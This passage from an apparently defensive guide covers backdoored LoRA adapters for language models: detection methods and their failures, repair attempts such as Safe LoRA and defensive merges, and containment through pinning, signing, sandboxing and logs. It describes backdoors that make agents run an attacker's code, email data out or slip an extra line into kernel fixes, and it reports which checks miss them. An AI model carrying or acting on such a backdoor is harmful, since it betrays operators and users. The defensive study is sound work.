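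Established methods can fail badly on a new task. STRIP, an older backdoor check, mixes other text into an input and flags unusually steady answers. In a trial on six of Lelle's adapters, its AUC was 0, meaning it rated every clean adapter more suspicious than every poisoned one.

Backdoors triggered by a topic can be harder to detect than those triggered by a sentence. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* tests LLMScan, which measures how parts of the model influence its output as it runs. LLMScan caught 72% and 89% of the poisoned versions of two adapters whose trigger was a sentence, but only 22% and 25% for two adapters whose trigger was a topic.

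Users can find good probes for topic triggers in their own work. A pharmaceutical laboratory, for example, can test its assistant on realistic but invented drug data, with dummy tools that record what the assistant tries to send. The user also has to decide what counts as abnormal. That was easy with Lelle's adapters, which answer with one of two labels, but it is much harder with an adapter that writes code or holds conversations.

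### Testing the exact set of adapters

Someone who plans to use several adapters at once has to test them together. Their corrections all affect the same model, so adapters that are harmless separately could in principle be harmful in combination. Ten adapters allow 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty combinations, and testing them one at a time covers ten of these.

Few users need all 1,023 combinations, so they can decide which ones they will run and repeat the probes on those. The tests should use the same base model, merging method and weighting of each adapter as the deployed model, since changing any of these produces a different model.

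Testing should also use the same hardware and serving software as deployment. In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) built a model that was about three times as likely to write vulnerable code on a chosen platform as elsewhere, given identical prompts. Such a model could pass tests on an office machine and still write vulnerable code more often on the targeted servers. Moving to another cloud provider or type of chip is therefore a reason to run the tests again.

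## Limiting the harm of an adapter that passed the checks

An adapter can pass every available check and still carry a backdoor. A user can try to repair the adapter by disabling the backdoor, or contain it by limiting the damage the model can do if the backdoor is triggered. Most repairs that target a particular backdoor require knowing its trigger, and someone who knows the trigger can usually just delete the adapter. Containment is more useful to most people because it doesn't require knowing the trigger.

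### Merging in a second adapter

In 2024 Liu and colleagues tried to counteract the backdoors in their tampered maths adapter with a defensive adapter. They assumed the defender knew the trigger. They trained the defensive adapter on harmless answers to questions containing the trigger, then merged it with the tampered one. The attacker's brand name then appeared in 75% of targeted answers, down from 92.5%. For the backdoor that made the model hostile to a politician, the positivity score rose from 31.79 to 47.95, still far below the clean adapter's 76.21. Doubling the defensive training data weakened the backdoors substantially further but didn't eliminate them.

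The smaller defensive adapter did little better than an ordinary coding adapter, which cut the brand name's rate to 80% and raised the positivity score to 45.38 when merged in. Much of the defensive adapter's effect may therefore have come from diluting the backdoor, which almost any merge would do. The further gain from doubling the data is better evidence that training on the trigger helped.

The repair had no visible cost on MathQA, where the brand-name adapter scored 0.2985 before it and 0.3038 after.

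A defender can merge in a general safety adapter without knowing the trigger. In the appendix to *LoRATK*, Liu and colleagues merged one into tampered adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gudipudi and colleagues had designed it in 2024 to reduce openly harmful output such as toxic language. The backdoors' success rate fell from 99.57% to 90.55% in medical adapters and from 99.60% to 98.46% in coding adapters. Most of the improvement came from the backdoor that makes the model insult the user. The safety adapter did much less against the backdoors that make it refuse ordinary requests or comply with harmful ones. The comparison doesn't include medical or coding scores, so it doesn't show whether the merge reduced performance on those tasks.

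That merge also ran the tampered adapter at 60% of its normal strength, so dilution may again explain part of the result. Another experiment in *LoRATK* suggests how much dilution alone can weaken a backdoor. While choosing merging weights for their attack, Liu and colleagues added the task adapter and the backdoor adapter at half strength each, equivalent to halving the scaling constant α of the finished adapter. The backdoor's success rate was 66.63%, down from 91.43% at full strength, while commonsense accuracy was slightly higher, at 86.65%, up from 84.89%. They didn't propose this as a defence, and a backdoor that works two times in three is still dangerous. But anyone can reduce an adapter's strength and rerun its benchmark to check whether it still performs its task well.

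### Removing the feed-forward part

Because backdoors often sit in the feed-forward layers, a user could delete an adapter's corrections to those layers and keep the rest. The user doesn't need to know the trigger, and this method worked well on some of the triggered backdoors described above. In the 2024 experiments it also left the maths skill intact, but the clean maths adapter had raised Llama-2's MathQA score by only about 2.5 points, so there was little improvement to lose.

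Removing the feed-forward part could reduce performance much more for an adapter that learned its skill in those layers. About 70% of the shared LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct change the feed-forward layers, compared with 20% for the older Llama-2-7B. The attention changes in these adapters were trained to work alongside the feed-forward ones and may work badly alone. A user can compare benchmark scores with and without the feed-forward part, but good scores don't rule out a backdoor, since attention layers can carry one too.

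If the publisher describes an adapter as changing only attention layers but the file also contains feed-forward corrections, that mismatch is a reason to reject the whole file.

### Safe LoRA

Hsu and colleagues designed Safe LoRA (2024) to restore refusals that fine-tuning has weakened. It requires no training data and no trigger. The defender does need two versions of the model's weights, from before and after the developer's safety fine-tuning. Llama-2 and Llama-2-chat are one such pair. For each matrix that the adapter changes, the method works as follows:

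1. Subtract the unaligned weights from the aligned ones: V = W_aligned − W_unaligned. The result records how the developer's training changed the matrix.
2. Compute Ĉ = VVᵀ / ‖V‖, where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped and ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
3. Multiply the adapter's correction, ΔW, by Ĉ and measure the cosine similarity between ĈΔW and ΔW. A value of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated.
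4. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, replace ΔW with ĈΔW. Otherwise leave the correction alone.

Multiplying by Ĉ keeps more of the adapter's changes in the directions where the developer's training changed the model most. Suppose V has an overall size of 1 and strengths of 0.8, 0.6 and 0 in three directions. Ĉ then multiplies the adapter's changes in those directions by 0.64, 0.36 and 0. Because ĈBA equals (ĈB)A, the repaired correction is still low-rank, and the user can store it as an ordinary adapter.

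The projection can remove useful changes along with harmful ones, and a higher threshold increases this risk by repairing more layers. V is also an imperfect guide to safety, because the training that turns a raw model into a chat model teaches it to follow instructions and hold conversations as well as to refuse harmful requests.

Hsu and colleagues mainly tested Safe LoRA on models fine-tuned with harmful examples, where it restored most of the refusals. This result concerns general loss of refusals and may not carry over to triggered backdoors. A backdoor that inserts a brand name or downloads a script doesn't have to oppose anything the model learned in safety training, so there is no particular reason to expect Safe LoRA's projection to remove it.

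In *SafeMERGE* (2025), Djuhera and colleagues keep the test for suspect layers but blend those layers with the corresponding layers of a safety-tuned model instead of projecting them. They report fewer harmful outputs than with other defences, including Safe LoRA, and little loss of task performance. They were also studying general loss of refusals.

### Retraining and steering

Dong and colleagues tested three defences against their own triggered backdoors. Two were detection methods, one analysing the singular values of the adapter's weights and the other scanning for prompts that set off the backdoor. The third, re-alignment, trains the model further in the hope of overwriting the backdoor. None was fully effective, and the researchers concluded that tampered adapters are difficult to detect or remove. Re-alignment also requires training data and computing time, and people often download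 an adapter to avoid needing these.

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations as it runs, without changing the weights. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues used it to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They first built a direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect backdoored models. This requires no knowledge of the trigger, but it worked no better than random directions. No single vector switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger.

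Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. MathQA scores stayed steady after Liu and colleagues merged in their defensive adapter, but MathQA is also multiple-choice, so those scores don't show that the model's written explanations were as good as before.

Recovering the trigger would make several of these repairs more practical. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that tries to extract those examples and reconstruct the trigger from them. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known harmful action and looked for the situation that would set it off. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A broader benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been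 Backdoored*, found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A user therefore can't yet count on having the trigger before something goes wrong.

### Restricting tools and network access

The damage from a backdoored agent depends heavily on what the agent is allowed to do. Microsoft published two pieces in November 2026 that illustrate this, although neither is specifically about LoRA adapters. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) concerns Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons, without retraining.

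*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an example in which a change of date activates the Lazarus backdoor during a routine task. The agent downloads the attacker's code and runs it with its existing permissions. Microsoft hadn't seen attackers use the technique, but it advises operators to give agents only the permissions they need, run the code they generate in isolated sandboxes, restrict outbound network traffic and require a person to approve high-impact actions such as running commands or changing permissions. This advice applies equally well to a stranger's adapter.

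These limits would have blocked the agent attacks described earlier. Dong and colleagues' agent had to fetch a script from the attacker's address, which it couldn't have done if the network allowed connections only to approved software sources. The pharmaceutical assistant in Red Hat's demonstration had to email data to an outsider, and a mail tool limited to the laboratory's own addresses would have blocked the message. The program that runs the tool has to enforce the restriction, because the backdoor may make the model ignore an instruction in its prompt.

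Human approval is weaker protection than a network block. Someone who has just asked an agent to install a program expects to see an installation command, and may approve the attacker's version without reading the download address. Approval works better when the agent rarely asks for it and the request shows exactly what will run.

### Keeping adapters separate and approved

An operator can turn off an unmerged adapter at any time, so they can run a suspicious request with and without it to see whether the adapter is responsible. An operator who merges adapters for speed should keep the original files and the untouched base model, to be able to rebuild the model without a bad adapter.

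Unmerged adapters are also easier to inspect. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. An unmerged adapter file already contains the difference from the base model.

The operator also has to make sure the file in use is the one that passed the checks. Pinning does this by recording the hash of the approved file and accepting no other. The record should cover the configuration file, the base model and the chat template as well as the adapter's weights. In the Malspark case, a user who always took the latest version could have received a malicious template after approving a harmless one.

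Pinning an adapter to a reviewed version helps only if the software checks that the file it loads matches that version. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw that AIR Security disclosed in September 2026 in four major coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Plugin marketplaces could pin a plugin to a reviewed version, and the agents requested that version but never verified that the code they ended up with matched it. A server should therefore compute an adapter's hash from the file itself each time it loads the adapter.

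Signing adds a record of who approved the file. The reviewer signs the hash with a private key, and the server loads only files with a valid signature. A reviewer can still sign a backdoored adapter by mistake.

Both measures fail if an outsider can reach the server's interface for loading adapters, which is the risk Red Hat describes. Operators who don't need to load adapters while the server is running should turn the feature off. Those who do should let only their own deployment system reach the interface.

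### Checking outputs and keeping logs

Restricting tools doesn't help when the harm is in the text itself, such as a bad drug recommendation or a flaw in code. A person or another program has to check the output before anyone relies on it. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, backdoored models fixed vulnerabilities correctly in ordinary projects, but in Linux kernel code they also inserted one extra line along with the correct fix. In this demonstration, the line only printed a message.

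The trigger was the project itself, which the models recognised from file paths and coding style, so a filter that searched requests for a suspicious phrase would have found nothing. Testing whether the vulnerability was gone wouldn't have exposed the extra line either, since the fix was correct. To find it, a reviewer would have had to ask why each changed line was there. If another model does the review, it should run without the suspect adapter, because the same trigger could affect the review too.

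Simple statistical filters are unlikely to be enough. In *LoRATK*, Liu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. Average perplexity was 7.88 with clean adapters and 8.16 with backdoored ones. They point out that a filter has to judge each answer separately, so with a gap this small it would reject too many harmless answers.

An operator needs a log to trace a bad answer to its cause, especially if the server changes adapters between requests. For each answer, the log should record the hash and strength of every adapter used, the base model's version and any tool calls. A request that led to a strange action may contain the trigger. If the operator has also kept the inputs, they can replay that request with each adapter removed in turn to find the one responsible, then search the log for other requests that activated it. These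 logs will often contain confidential material, so they need protection too.

### What hubs can do and what they can't

Hubs could scan the weights of every upload before anyone downloads it, flag unusual layer layouts, publish hashes, support signatures and show when an adapter's files have changed. They can also remove a bad adapter and warn account holders who downloaded it, although they can't recall the copies. Dong and colleagues disclosed their findings to Hugging Face, which acknowledged them and recommended checking the projects reported on a vulnerability platform. They did so and found no tampered adapters listed.

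Only the user, or whoever runs the model for them, can decide which tools it gets, which addresses it can reach and who reviews its answers. Hub operators don't know whether an adapter will write fictional dialogue on a laptop or run commands on a company's servers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends combining a secure build and deployment process with testing, monitoring in production and governance, and acknowledges that no complex system can guarantee that every risk is removed. For someone running an adapter at home, a sensible minimum is to keep it unmerged, pin the file and give the model no access to private files, commands or the network.
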